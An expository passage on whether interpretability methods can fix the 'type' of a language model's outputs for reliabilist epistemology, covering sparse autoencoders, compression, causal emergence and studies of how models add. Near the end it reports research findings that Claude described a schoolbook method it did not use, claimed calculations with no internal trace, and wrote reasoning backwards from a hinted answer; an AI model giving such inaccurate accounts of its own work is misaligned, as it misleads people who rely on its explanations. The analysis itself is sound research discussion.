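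Someone still has to decide which new cases a mapping must cover. Wu and colleagues tried new price limits, irrelevant text and a different pair of answers, while Sutter and colleagues tried new names. A mapping could pass all of these tests and still fail on prices in another currency. Choosing the new cases is like choosing a range of evaluation, but it is easier to do fairly because researchers can choose them before they know whether the swaps will succeed. A person who wants to rely on a model would naturally choose the kind of question she intends to ask it. Even then, more than one algorithm may pass, as happened with Alpaca, where the algorithm that checks the lower limit and the one that checks both limits each passed.

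## How fine should the description be? Features, compression and causal strength, 2013 to 2026

The two algorithms that passed the test for Alpaca don't conflict, because one is a more detailed version of the other. In such cases we know roughly what the network does and have to decide how much detail to include in the description. That choice can change a reliabilist's verdict.

Researchers have to choose how fine a description to use whenever they break a network's activity into features, because with their usual tool they have to set the number of features in advance.

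### How a sparse autoencoder works

At each layer, a language model's activity is a long list of numbers, 768 of them in GPT-2 small. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite this list in terms of a dictionary of features. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, describe its two parts. The encoder turns the activity x into a list f with one number for each dictionary entry, and the decoder uses f to rebuild the activity:

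f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

rebuilt x = W_dec f + b_dec

The function σ keeps most of the numbers in f at zero and allows none below it. Each entry has its own direction in W_dec, and the decoder adds up the directions of the active entries, each multiplied by its number in f. Training adjusts both parts to minimise

squared difference between x and rebuilt x + λ × penalty for active features

The squared difference favours accuracy, and the penalty favours using few features at a time. Researchers have to choose λ and the size of the dictionary. They then work out what a feature stands for by looking at the texts that activate it.

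### Why one feature becomes several

A larger dictionary often has several features where a smaller one has a single feature. Earlier researchers found that a feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, split into three in a larger dictionary: one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded ordinary text.

The penalty for active features encourages this. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary of six features needs two, "blue" and "square", to describe a blue square. A dictionary of nine can have a feature for each combination and needs only one. Both rebuild the activity perfectly, but the larger dictionary incurs a smaller penalty, even if the network always handles colour and shape separately.

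Leask and colleagues asked whether any dictionary is canonical, meaning unique, complete and made of features that can't be broken down further. To test completeness, they added features from a larger dictionary to a smaller one. If the rebuilding error falls, the smaller dictionary was missing some information. If it rises, the smaller dictionary already had the information, which is now counted twice. They did this with eight dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 entries for one layer of GPT-2 small, and two for Gemma 2 2B.

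The smaller dictionaries were incomplete. For example, the GPT-2 dictionary with 1,536 entries had a feature for the phrase "make sure", but the one with 768 entries had no similar feature. The smaller dictionary's average error was 3.292 on text that activated this feature, compared with 2.703 on other text. The larger dictionary's error also rose on text that activated the feature, but only by half as much.

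Using a very large dictionary does not seem to solve this. Leask and colleagues trained a second sparse autoencoder on the features of a dictionary with 49,152 entries, to see whether it could rebuild them from a much smaller set. It split the feature for Albert Einstein into features for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German things, electricity and words starting with a capital E. As a check, they gave the language model GPT-4o-mini descriptions of the parts and asked which of five features they came from. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

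This second result is weaker than the first. The smaller set accounted for only about 55% of the variation among the original features, and being able to write a feature as a sum of others doesn't show that the network builds it that way. Still, the two results together make it hard to defend any particular size as the correct one, and Leask and colleagues recommend choosing whichever size suits the task.

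Williams and colleagues point out that splitting looks like a defect only if we assume there is one true way to divide up a network. But splitting still matters to a reliabilist who sorts outputs by the features behind them. Suppose a network is right about 90% of blue things but only 60% of blue squares. Its answer about a blue square could then belong to a type that is 90% or 60% reliable, depending on how many entries a researcher gave the dictionary.

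### Features with gaps

A feature may also not mean what it appears to mean. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied a dictionary for Gemma 2 2B with a feature for "starts with S". The feature was active for most words that start with S, but not for "short", although the model could spell that word. A different feature, active only for variants of "short", carried the information instead. Its direction was only about a fifth as close to "starts with S" as the main feature's, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount.

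To check that the model used this information, Chanin and colleagues set the "short" feature to zero, which affected the model's answer about the first letter far more than zeroing any other feature. When they removed the part of the feature that pointed towards "starts with S" before zeroing it, the effect almost disappeared. They call this feature absorption, because the specific feature has absorbed part of the general one.

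The penalty for active features is again responsible. The word "short" always starts with S, so a dictionary can use one fewer active feature if its feature for "short" also represents the first letter. Chanin and colleagues reproduced the effect in a simulation with four known features. The sparse autoencoder recovered all four when they occurred independently. When one occurred only alongside another, the autoencoder's version of the more general feature failed to activate in cases where the specific one was present. They found absorption in every language-model sparse autoencoder they tested, including hundreds made by others, and it was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries.

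This is a more serious problem for a reliabilist than splitting. If she defines a type as "answers about first letters given while the 'starts with S' feature was active", the type leaves out "short", even though the network seems to use the same information for it as for other words. The type's boundary then reflects how someone trained the dictionary rather than a difference in how the network works. A simple classifier trained directly on the network's activity to recognise first letters did better than any of the dictionaries, but training one requires knowing what to look for.

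### Do the features beat simpler methods?

If these features were the units a network works with, they should be good for detecting what it represents and for changing what it does. In early 2025, two studies compared them with simpler methods and found little advantage. *AxBench* (2025) tested ways of steering a language model, or getting it to bring a chosen concept into its answers, and found that asking for the concept in the prompt worked best. Comparing the network's average activity with and without a concept was also a better way to detect that concept than using a sparse autoencoder. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) used features to train classifiers for a wide range of tasks. These classifiers beat ordinary ones on some datasets, but not consistently.

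The dispute continues in *Steering LLMs?* (2026), which argues that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines at steering. Its experiments use the AxBench ratings, a larger Gemma 2 model and material from several Stack Exchange forums.

The steering comparison is only indirect evidence about which description of a network is correct, whichever side is right. Prompting works very well but gives us no information about what happens inside. A feature could be a poor tool for steering and still play a real part in the network's computation.

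### Representations a model can put into words

Gurnee and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tried to find a special set of representations without choosing a dictionary size. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), they used the model's own vocabulary as the list of features. For each word or word fragment the model can output, they calculated which direction in its activity makes the model more likely to produce that word, either immediately or later, averaged over a thousand texts. "J-space" is their name for the activity that a few of these directions can describe.

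In one test, researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting. The J-space contained "nine" in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones, although neither word appeared in the output. This looks very much like a record of the calculation's steps.

They also asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and then name it. Before it answered, they replaced its representation of the sport with another sport's. They split each representation into the part inside the J-space, which accounted for only 6–7% of its variance, and the part outside. Replacing the J-space part put the new sport among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they replaced the rest, scaled to the same strength.

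With the J-space suppressed, the model could hardly do reasoning that required an unstated intermediate step, but it did about as well as before on multiple-choice questions and at judging whether a text was positive or negative. It did better on maths problems when it could write out its working.

So the J-space does have a special role in reporting and in some kinds of reasoning. The evidence for this is better than the evidence for any particular dictionary, because it comes from interventions. But much of the model's work happens outside the J-space. When the model continued a passage that needed an adjective next, it chose one without "adjective" appearing in the J-space. The word appeared only when Gurnee and colleagues asked the model what part of speech came next. They can't yet predict which tasks will use the J-space. They also acknowledge that there is no unique way to break activity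 down into these directions, and that their limit on the number of directions is "somewhat arbitrary".

A reliabilist therefore can't use the J-space to sort every output. She could still separate answers that depend on it from answers that don't, which might be a real difference between processes. But the experiments show only that some correct answers depend on the J-space, not that answers that depend on it are correct more often than others.

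### The shortest description

If experiments don't single out one level of detail, perhaps a general criterion can. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose choosing the dictionary that gives the shortest description of the network's activity. They imagine sending the activity to a friend, who must be able to rebuild it to within an agreed error. For each active feature, the sender has to say which entry it is and how active it is, so the number of bits needed is at most about

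active features × (bits per value + log₂ of the dictionary's size)

For a typical GPT-2 dictionary with 25,000 entries, 65 of them active at a time and 7 bits per value, this comes to 1,405 bits. Sending GPT-2's 768 numbers without a dictionary takes 5,376 bits. At the other extreme, a dictionary could have a separate entry for every possible text of 128 word fragments, so only one entry would ever be active. Ayonrinde and colleagues give 13,993 bits for this, but they seem to have multiplied the two terms in the brackets instead of adding them. Their formula gives about 2,006 bits. The typical dictionary still gives the shortest description, though it has the advantage of not having to rebuild the activity exactly.

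One test of the criterion used images of handwritten digits and compared dictionaries with the same reconstruction error. Dictionaries with many active features tended to describe the digits as small dots and fragments, while those with very few had entries that looked like whole digits. The shortest description used pen strokes, which people would probably choose too.

The criterion also limits splitting. Suppose 10% of pictures contain something blue and 10% contain a square. If a feature is active in a proportion p of cases, it takes on average H(p) bits to say whether it is active, where

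H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Two separate features for "blue" and "square" take 0.94 bits per picture. The alternative is three features, for "blue but not square", "square but not blue" and "blue square". If blue things are no more likely than others to be square, the three features take 0.95 bits, so it's better to keep two. If 8% of pictures contain a blue square, the three features take only 0.69 bits, so they are better.

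In this example, the right dictionary depends on how often blue squares appear in the pictures, even if the network treats them the same way however often they appear. It also depends on how much error the friend will accept and on the code. Ayonrinde and colleagues show, for instance, that mentioning "bird" only after "animal" takes fewer bits than having separate features for birds and other animals. The criterion therefore gives one answer only after someone has chosen the pictures, the acceptable error and the code, and even then several dictionaries could tie.

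There is also no reason to expect the shortest description to group outputs by how often they are true, because it describes the network's activity and not its mistakes. Shortness alone doesn't make a description a good explanation either. Ayonrinde and Jaburi remark that compressing a file doesn't obviously help anyone understand it.

A reliabilist could instead look for the shortest description of which answers were right, though Ayonrinde and colleagues don't propose this. Suppose the friend already knows how long each of the invented model's 400 sums was and which mechanism computed it. The sender states a success rate for each type, which takes about ½ log₂ n bits for a type with n members, and then uses those rates to send a compressed list of right and wrong answers.

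| How the sums are sorted | Bits for the list | Bits for the rates | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All together | 244 | 4 | 248 |
| By mechanism | 241 | 8 | 249 |
| By length | 167 | 8 | 175 |
| By mechanism and length | 154 | 13 | 167 |
| Each sum by itself | 0 | 400 | 400 |

These results are encouraging. Sorting by mechanism and length is worth the trouble, but sorting by mechanism alone isn't. Types with a single member do badly, because giving each sum its own success rate of 0% or 100% takes longer than listing the answers. We also can't sort the sums by whether the answer was right, which ruined Beebe's rule, because the friend doesn't know in advance which answers are right.

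The best choice depends on how much evidence we have. With a tenth as many sums in the same proportions, sorting by length takes about 21.0 bits and sorting by both length and mechanism takes about 21.5, so we should ignore the mechanism. With far more sums, even a tiny difference between Wednesdays and other days would be worth including. This makes sense as advice about which success rates to use at a given point, but it's strange as an account of what makes an output justified, because the relevant type would change as we collected more data about a process that had stayed the same.

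### Causes that are no more specific than they need to be

Another proposal comes from the philosophy of causation. In 1992 Stephen Yablo described a pigeon, Sophie, who had learned to peck at red things and nothing else. She saw a scarlet triangle and pecked. The scarlet colour was enough to make her peck, but she would also have pecked at a crimson triangle, so "scarlet" is too specific as the cause. "Coloured" is too broad, since she wouldn't have pecked at a blue one. Yablo called a cause proportional if it includes what the effect required and nothing more. Here the proportional cause is the triangle's redness.

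James Woodward has developed a version of this idea for his own theory, in which a cause is something we could change to change the effect. A well-chosen cause should have different values where the effect differs, and shouldn't distinguish cases in which the effect is the same. This suggests that a dictionary should split "red" into "scarlet" and "crimson" only if the network's output depends on the shade.

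Laura Franklin-Hall objected in 2016 that the requirement doesn't favour the broader description. Suppose we describe the cause with a variable that has just two values, "scarlet" and "cyan". Sophie pecks if the target is scarlet and doesn't if it's cyan, so the values of the cause match those of the effect perfectly. This description therefore meets the requirement as well as "red" and "not red" does.

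If the values must cover every possibility, the proportional cause becomes a long list of everything that could make Sophie peck, including someone tickling her chin or stimulating her brain with an electrode. Saying that one of those things happened would be almost uninformative. So the requirement either doesn't select the broader description or selects one that is far too broad.

Woodward has since emphasised a related condition, that finer details should make no further difference once we know the broader fact. If we know the target is red, its exact shade doesn't affect whether Sophie pecks. This supports "red" over "scarlet" in an experiment where the targets differ only in colour. But someone has to decide to consider coloured targets and not electrodes, which is much like choosing a range of evaluation.

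No one in this exchange was discussing reliability, and the requirement is hard to apply to it because the proportional cause depends on the effect we choose. If the effect is that a network outputs "elm", the proportional cause is whatever all the states that lead to "elm" have in common. A careful comparison of leaf shapes then belongs to the same type as the dividing network's arithmetic, because both end in "elm".

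Suppose instead that the effect is whether the output is true. The cause that fits this effect best has two values, "a state that leads to a true output" and "a state that leads to a false one". The first type is 100% reliable and the second is 0% reliable, which is the collapse Dutant and Olsson found in Beebe's rule. A reliabilist could exclude such causes, but would then need a different rule for choosing among the rest.

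### The scale with the strongest causes

Erik Hoel, Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi proposed in 2013 that we can measure how strongly the states of a system determine what happens next, and that a coarse description sometimes scores higher than a fine one. They called this causal emergence. Their measure, effective information, supposes that we set the system to each of its possible states equally often:

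effective information = average, over all starting states, of D(what follows that state, what follows on average)

D measures, in bits, how much the probabilities of the next states after the given starting state differ from their average probabilities. To calculate it, we divide each possible next state's probability after the given starting state by its average probability and take log₂ of the result. We then average these logarithms, weighting each by that next state's probability after the given starting state.

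Hoel's simplest example is a system with four states. Three of them each lead at random to any of those three, and the fourth always leads back to itself.

| State now | Next: 1 | Next: 2 | Next: 3 | Next: 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

1. If we start in each state equally often, every next state has an average probability of 1/4.
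2. After state 1, 2 or 3, three next states have a probability of 1/3. Each of these states therefore scores log₂(1/3 ÷ 1/4), which is 0.415 bits.
3. After state 4, one next state has a probability of 1, so state 4 scores log₂(1 ÷ 1/4), or 2 bits.
4. The average is (3 × 0.415 + 2) ÷ 4, or about 0.81 bits.

We can now merge states 1, 2 and 3 into a single state, "moving", and call state 4 "fixed". Each of these two states always leads to itself. If we start in each equally often, both score log₂(1 ÷ 1/2), so the effective information is 1 bit. By this measure the coarse description is better, because it leaves out the random movement among states 1, 2 and 3.

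Frederick Eberhardt and Lin Lin Lee criticised the theory in 2022, arguing among other things that setting the system to each state equally often brings in probabilities that often have nothing to do with the system itself. Under the fine description, the four-state system starts in state 4 a quarter of the time, and under the coarse one, half the time. If we use a quarter for both, both score 0.81 bits, and if we use a half for both, both score 1 bit. The coarse description's whole advantage therefore comes from changing how often the system starts in state 4. Merging states can never raise the score if the starting probabilities stay the same.

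Hoel's earlier work contains a possible answer. In 2017 he compared choosing a scale with choosing a code for a noisy telephone line, where a good code avoids signals that are easily mistaken for one another. On this view, each scale allows a different set of interventions on the system, so it's reasonable to try each intervention equally often. But someone working with the fine description could also choose to start in state 4 half of the time, so it isn't clear why this should count in favor of only the coarse description.

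Eberhardt and Lee also object that interventions on merged states can be ambiguous. This does no harm in Hoel's example, because states 1, 2 and 3 have the same effects. But suppose the fourth state is a fault from which a program never recovers, and that states 1 and 2 never lead to it but state 3 does 30% of the time. If we merge the three working states, the program seems to have a 10% chance of failing at the next step whichever state it's in, which is wrong for all three. The coarse description still has more effective information, 0.76 bits compared with 0.69, even though it hides when the program is in state 3, which anyone relying on the program would want to know.

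Renzo Comolatti and Hoel reported in 2022 that causal emergence also appears with more than a dozen other measures of causation. This makes it less likely that the effect is a peculiarity of one formula, but it doesn't remove the ambiguity in the example with the fault. Hoel has since revised the theory so that it divides a system's causal contributions among several scales. This may describe a complex system better, but it no longer singles out one scale, which a reliabilist would need to choose a type.

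Even if one scale of description always had the highest effective information, that measure depends only on how well a system's states determine what comes next, not on whether its outputs are true. A machine that always answered one more than the correct sum would score the same as a machine that always added correctly.

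## How language models add: three accounts of one skill, 2023 to 2026

General criteria such as shortness and causal strength don't settle how finely to describe a network. A reliabilist might still hope that the right level of detail becomes obvious once researchers understand a particular mechanism well. Addition is a good test of this hope, because everyone agrees on the right answers and several groups have studied how language models produce them.

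### The clock and the pizza

The first detailed results came from very small networks that researchers trained on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a 12-hour clock, so 8 + 6 is 2. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) recounts that networks that mastered the task placed the numbers around circles. In 2023, two groups gave different accounts of what the networks did next.

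- **The clock:** the network adds the two angles. On a clock face, 8 is at 240° and 6 is at 180°. Together they make 420°, which is a full turn plus 60°, or 2 o'clock.
- **The pizza:** the network finds the direction halfway between the two numbers, which is 210°, and then doubles it. This also gives 420°.

Neel Nanda and colleagues described the clock, and Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found that the pizza described some networks better. The two methods compute the same function but have different weak points. The midpoint between opposite numbers, such as 8 and 2, is the centre of the circle, which gives no direction to double. A network using the pizza method should therefore make more errors on opposite numbers than on neighbouring ones, while the clock treats all pairs alike.

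### Many narrow rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, asked whether full-sized language models do arithmetic by a general method or from memory. They studied two sizes of Llama 3, Pythia 6.9B and GPT-J. They copied activity from one problem into another to find the parts of each model that affect the answer. In the smaller Llama, these parts accounted for 96% of its performance on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. In the later layers, about 200 neurons per layer (roughly 1.5%) were enough for each operation.

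Many of these neurons responded to simple patterns. On 226 − 68, for example, one neuron was active because the answer lay between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of answers in that range. Other neurons responded to patterns such as an even first number. Each neuron raised the right answer's score only a little, but together they made it the highest. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", and conclude that the models neither follow a robust algorithm nor memorise every answer.

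They sorted 91% of the most important neurons by type of rule, then switched off the neurons for one type at a time. Accuracy on problems to which the rule applied fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and it fell less on other problems. They also switched off neurons from several rules that applied to the same problem. In Pythia, switching off 25 such neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage of training they examined, so they saw no sign that the model had a separate method to fall back on.

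These experiments are good evidence that the neurons matter, but weaker evidence that the model has no algorithm, because a neuron that follows a narrow rule could be part of a general method. Nikankin and colleagues also acknowledge that they chose the types of rule by looking for patterns people would recognise.

### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark studied GPT-J and Pythia 6.9B too, along with Llama 3.1 8B. They gave each model all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia 77.2% and Llama 98%. They propose that the models represent each number by its position on a line and on four circles, which together make a kind of helix:

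helix(a) = C × [a, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

T is the interval at which a circle repeats, and C is a matrix that they fitted to the model's activity. To add, the model rotates the circles as in the clock method. For 36 + 59, the angles would be:

| Circle repeats every | 36 | 59 | Added, less full turns | What the result means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | The sum is odd |
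| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | It is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | It ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | Its last two digits are 95 |

"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" tested whether GPT-J uses a helix to represent numbers by recording its activity for the first number in one sum, rebuilding that activity from the helix formula, and putting the rebuilt version into a different sum. At the most effective layer, this raised the score of the first sum's answer by 7.21, about 86% of the 8.34 gained by copying the actual activity. Rebuilding the activity from a polynomial with the same number of terms raised the score by 3.09. Layers 14 to 18 seem to build a helix for the total, and layers 19 to 27 seem to turn it into an answer.

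Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate the step that combines the two helices into a third. They suspect that GPT-J uses trigonometric identities, as in the clock method. But the clock and pizza methods both start from circles and reach the same result, and they differ in how they do this step. The experiments are therefore better evidence of how GPT-J stores numbers than of which algorithm it uses to add them. The evidence for a helix representing the sum was weaker in Llama, and Kantamneni and Tegmark thought Llama probably used a modified method.

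A later study, *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026), supports the view that Llama 3.1 8B adds using circles. It tested the model on questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model adds 8 and 6 to get 14 and then converts 14 to February, without adding on the circle of 12 in which it also arranges the months. The same 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in one layer, compute the sums for several tasks, with a separate group of neurons for each circle used to add. Goodfire, the company behind the study, reports in its summary, *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, that researchers could change the month in the answer by altering the circles. But they had to enlarge the circles to many times their natural size, and they describe their account as incomplete.

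### An estimate and a last digit

The third account concerns Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in 2024. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) explains that the model adds 36 and 59 along two paths at once. One path estimates the size of the sum, using features that indicate it is near 92. The other works out the last digit, using features that indicate that the numbers end in 6 and 9, so the sum must end in 5. The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

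The researchers tested this by suppressing features. When they suppressed the feature for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, as if both numbers ended in 9, and the features for the rough size of the sum stayed mostly intact. When they suppressed the feature for a number ending in 9, the model answered 91, although two numbers ending in 6 have a sum ending in 2. The paths therefore seem partly separate, but the account doesn't predict the exact result of every change. Anthropic cautions that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even for short prompts, and that some mechanisms it finds may be artefacts of the tools.

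### Rivals or levels?

The first two accounts both describe GPT-J and Pythia, so their differences can't be due only to the models studied. They may describe the same process at different levels. A neuron that is active when a sum ends in 5 follows a narrow rule, and it also responds to one position on the circle that repeats every 10. Kantamneni and Tegmark described the inputs to GPT-J's 4,587 most important neurons as mixtures of a straight line and waves that repeat every 2, 5, 10 or 100. When they replaced the real inputs with these mixtures, the neurons worked about 75% as well. Many of the rules that seem unrelated could therefore be parts of a few rotations.

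Williams and colleagues give a similar example from biology. One explanation can treat a neuron's firing as a simple step, while another explains the firing by the opening and closing of ion channels. If Claude used a helix, the helix would explain Claude's two paths in the same way. The smaller circles would supply the last digit, and the line and the largest circle would supply the approximate size.

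Nikankin and colleagues think that circles are only part of the mechanism, and that the model combines many independent rules in no particular order. Kantamneni and Tegmark instead think that GPT-J first builds a single representation of the total and then converts it into an answer. In some layers, a nine-number helix for the total worked better as a replacement for the model's activity than a standard 27-number summary of that activity. This favours a shared total, though not decisively. In the small GPT-2 that Pîslar and colleagues studied, the total also seemed to be present in layers where the network hadn't yet added anything.

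### Longer numbers and other formats

None of the accounts explains how a model adds very long numbers. GPT-J takes in each whole number up to 361 as a single piece of text, and Llama 3.1 does so up to 999. They take in longer numbers as several pieces, which they must also combine. Gemma 2 9B takes in every digit separately, and Kantamneni and Tegmark infer that it must use further algorithms. Nikankin and colleagues warn that their conclusions may not hold for models that take in digits separately.

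The mechanisms found for short numbers wouldn't extend easily to long ones. A rule about answers between 150 and 180 doesn't apply to a seven-digit sum. On the helix, 95 and 195 have the same position on all four circles, so only the line separates them, and the line is imprecise. Kantamneni and Tegmark calculated that GPT-J would correctly solve fewer than 20% of sums with answers below 100 if it added using only a line. The two-path method would need an estimate within 5 of the true total, which for a sum of about five million is an error of at most one part in a million. Whichever account is correct, accuracy on two-digit sums is therefore poor evidence of accuracy on seven-digit ones.

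The mechanisms seem to work across a wider range of formats than lengths. The feature in Claude for adding 6 and 9 was also active in a table of astronomical measurements and in journal citations. In one citation, the model predicted the year 1995 by adding the volume number, 36, to 1959, the year before the journal began. When researchers replaced that feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

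In these cases the model first has to recognise that it should add and work out which numbers to use, so it can fail even if it adds perfectly. Kantamneni and Tegmark also got much better results when they put an instruction or a short introduction before the sum than when they gave the sum by itself. An account of the addition step doesn't explain this difference.

### Explaining the mistakes

Nikankin and colleagues considered two explanations for wrong answers. The model might have too few neurons with rules that apply to a problem, or those neurons might not raise the right answer's score enough. They compared 50 correct answers with 50 wrong ones. The problems the model got wrong had more relevant neurons on average, which counts against the first explanation. The neurons' combined support for the right answer was slightly lower on those problems, which fits the second. But a slight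 average difference doesn't explain why the model gets a particular sum wrong, and the second explanation does little more than restate that the right answer didn't score highly enough.

The helix account does better with GPT-J. More than half of GPT-J's wrong answers were numbers. Of these, 45.7% were exactly 10 too small and 27.9% exactly 10 too large. The geometry makes such errors unsurprising because numbers that differ by 10, such as 85 and 95, have the same position on the three smaller circles and are only 36° apart on the largest. By contrast, 94 and 95 are on opposite sides of the smallest circle.

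Errors of 10 don't favour the helix over the two-path account, though. If the estimate for 36 + 59 fell to 88, the nearest number ending in 5 would be 85. Someone who used the schoolbook method and forgot to carry the 1 would also get 85. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether missed carries were to blame, in which case answers that were 10 too small should have come disproportionately from sums whose last digits add up to 10 or more. They found no significant difference between these errors and the others.

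"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" attributes GPT-J's wrong answers to the step that turns the total into an answer. In the final layer, the model's scores for possible answers rise and fall every 10 numbers and also lean towards smaller numbers. This would explain why answers are more often 10 too small than 10 too large, and why the model does worse on larger sums. The explanation is plausible, but ruling out missed carries doesn't show that the total was correct before the last layers. The explanation also doesn't cover the wrong answers that weren't numbers.

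Williams and colleagues recommend studying where a model's performance breaks down, because different algorithms can fail in different ways. Here the pattern of failure is evidence against the schoolbook method but doesn't distinguish between the helix and the two paths. Claude answered 36 + 59 correctly, so that example can't show how its two paths go wrong.

### The model's own description

When researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. Anthropic suggests that models learn to explain arithmetic by imitating people's written explanations, but learn to do the calculation internally without such guidance.

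The best evidence against Claude's description is that the features for the rough size of the sum stayed mostly intact when the last-digit path was disrupted. In the schoolbook method, the tens column depends on the carry from the ones column. The answer of 98 after the suppression is weaker evidence, because the schoolbook method also gives 98 for 39 + 59.

Claude gave the description after the answer, so it can't be part of the process that produced the answer. A reliabilist could use it only as evidence about that process, and here it would mislead her. The schoolbook method works for numbers of any length, so she might expect the model to add long numbers as accurately as short ones.

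Reasoning that a model writes before its answer is different, because the model uses the earlier text when it produces the later text. The written steps can therefore be part of the process, but Anthropic found that they aren't always what they seem:

- When Claude had to find the square root of 0.64, it had features for an intermediate step, the square root of 64, that matched its written reasoning.
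- When it had to find the cosine of a large number, it sometimes claimed to have done a calculation of which the researchers found no trace.
- When the researchers gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards and wrote steps that led to the hinted answer.

Classifying all three as "answers with written working" groups together processes that could differ greatly in reliability. In the third case, the answer is only as reliable as the hint.

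Those findings date from March 2025. The later experiments by Gurnee and colleagues on Claude Sonnet 4.5 suggest that written steps can do some of the work of internal ones, but that the model's text can omit steps. The experiments don't show how often a newer model's written steps match its internal ones.

A reader doesn't always need to know how a model adds. If she checks a written addition line by line and every line is right, the answer is right too. But then her own checking justifies her belief, so she no longer has to rely on the model.

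### One sum under Beebe's and Lyons's rules

Neither Beebe nor Lyons applied his rule to these findings, so the following extends their views. Suppose a model answers 95 to 36 + 59, and that each account of addition is true of it in turn.

Beebe's full rule makes any true answer 100% reliable, so his first filter, which requires the same problem, algorithm and architecture, is more useful by itself. If the model adds by rotating a helix, the filter puts all its sums in one type, which would be 80.5% reliable for GPT-J over the 10,000 sums. Lyons could divide them further by the size of the answer, if the lean towards smaller numbers is a lawful effect on processing. Suppose the model gets 90% of sums with answers near 95 right, but only 60% of those with answers near 180. With a threshold of 85%, the answer 95 would count as reliable under Lyons's rule but not under Beebe's filter.

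If the model uses many narrow rules, both philosophers first need to know what counts as the algorithm. It could be "apply every rule that fits and combine the results", which covers all sums. Or it could be the particular rules that apply to this sum, and then the type shrinks quickly:

| Rules that apply | Sums left, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| The answer ends in 5 | 1,000 |
| The answer is also between 90 and 99 | 96 |
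| The numbers also end in 6 and 9, in that order | 9 |
| The first number is also between 30 and 39 | 1 |

The last row raises the single-case problem again. Lyons's test of unitariness is whether a smaller part of the mechanism could do part of the job alone. The experiments that switched off neurons don't settle this, because removing one type of rule usually lowered accuracy without destroying the ability.

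If the model computes an estimate and a last digit on two paths, the paths may count as separate processes under Lyons's test, each with its own reliability. GPT-J's errors illustrate how much this could matter, though nobody has shown that GPT-J adds this way. An answer that is off by exactly 10 still has the right last digit, so GPT-J got the last digit right in at least 87% of sums. With a threshold of 85%, we could trust the last digit of its answer but not the whole answer. Beebe's filter depends on finding one problem that the model is solving, so it yields a single verdict on the whole answer.

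Beebe and Lyons would also treat the questions about months that Llama answers differently. Beebe's filter separates finding a month from finding a sum because they are different problems, even though the same 28 neurons do the adding. For Lyons, the complete procedures differ because only one converts months to numbers and back, but the addition step could be the same process in both. Mistakes in that step on questions about months would then lower its reliability for ordinary sums too.

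## Using mechanisms to predict errors, 2022 to 2026

The three accounts of addition assign the same answer to different types, and the experiments didn't settle which type mattered. Someone who wants to rely on a model could instead choose whichever description best predicts which new outputs will be wrong. This criterion is attractive because she cares about reliability mainly to predict errors, and because researchers can test it.

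As Rathkopf argued, a good track record isn't enough by itself. The criterion requires something in the new case that shows whether to expect a higher or lower success rate than usual.

### Checking whether the model took its usual steps

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, carried out the main test. They mostly used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model from 2024, and gave it five tasks:

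- deciding whether a price lies between two limits, as Alpaca did
- working out which of two people in a sentence receives something
- naming the country a city is in
- answering multiple-choice exam questions
- obeying an instruction to pretend not to know the Harry Potter books

For each task, the researchers took an algorithm from earlier research and found the network activity that represented its intermediate values. They then tried to tell right answers from wrong ones using that activity.

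Their main method, counterfactual simulation, checks whether the key values are in place. Suppose the model says that Kyoto is in Japan. The check would go like this:

1. Record the activity that should stand for the country while the model answers the question about Kyoto.
2. Insert this activity while the model answers a different question, such as which country Lima is in, that it normally gets right.
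3. See whether the answer changes from Peru to Japan.
4. Repeat with many other questions that the model gets right, and count how often the answer becomes Japan.

If the answer nearly always becomes Japan, the method predicts that the original answer was right, without anyone having to know where Kyoto is. When an algorithm has several intermediate values, Huang and colleagues check each one separately. When they did this for prices, they noticed that the model might answer "no" if a price fails the check on the lower limit, without checking the upper one. This is another reason to doubt Buijsman's assumption that a system takes the same steps for every input.

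The other method, value probing, reads the intermediate value directly. In the task with two people, the value is whether the answer is the first name or the second. Huang and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell these two values apart, using cases the model had got right. For a new sentence, the score is the classifier's confidence in the more likely value. This takes less compute because it doesn't require running the model repeatedly.

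They compared both methods with two older ones. One uses the model's confidence, meaning the probabilities it gives to the words in its answer. The other trains a classifier to tell right answers from wrong ones, using the model's activity at a place such as the end of the question, which researchers choose without knowing what it does.

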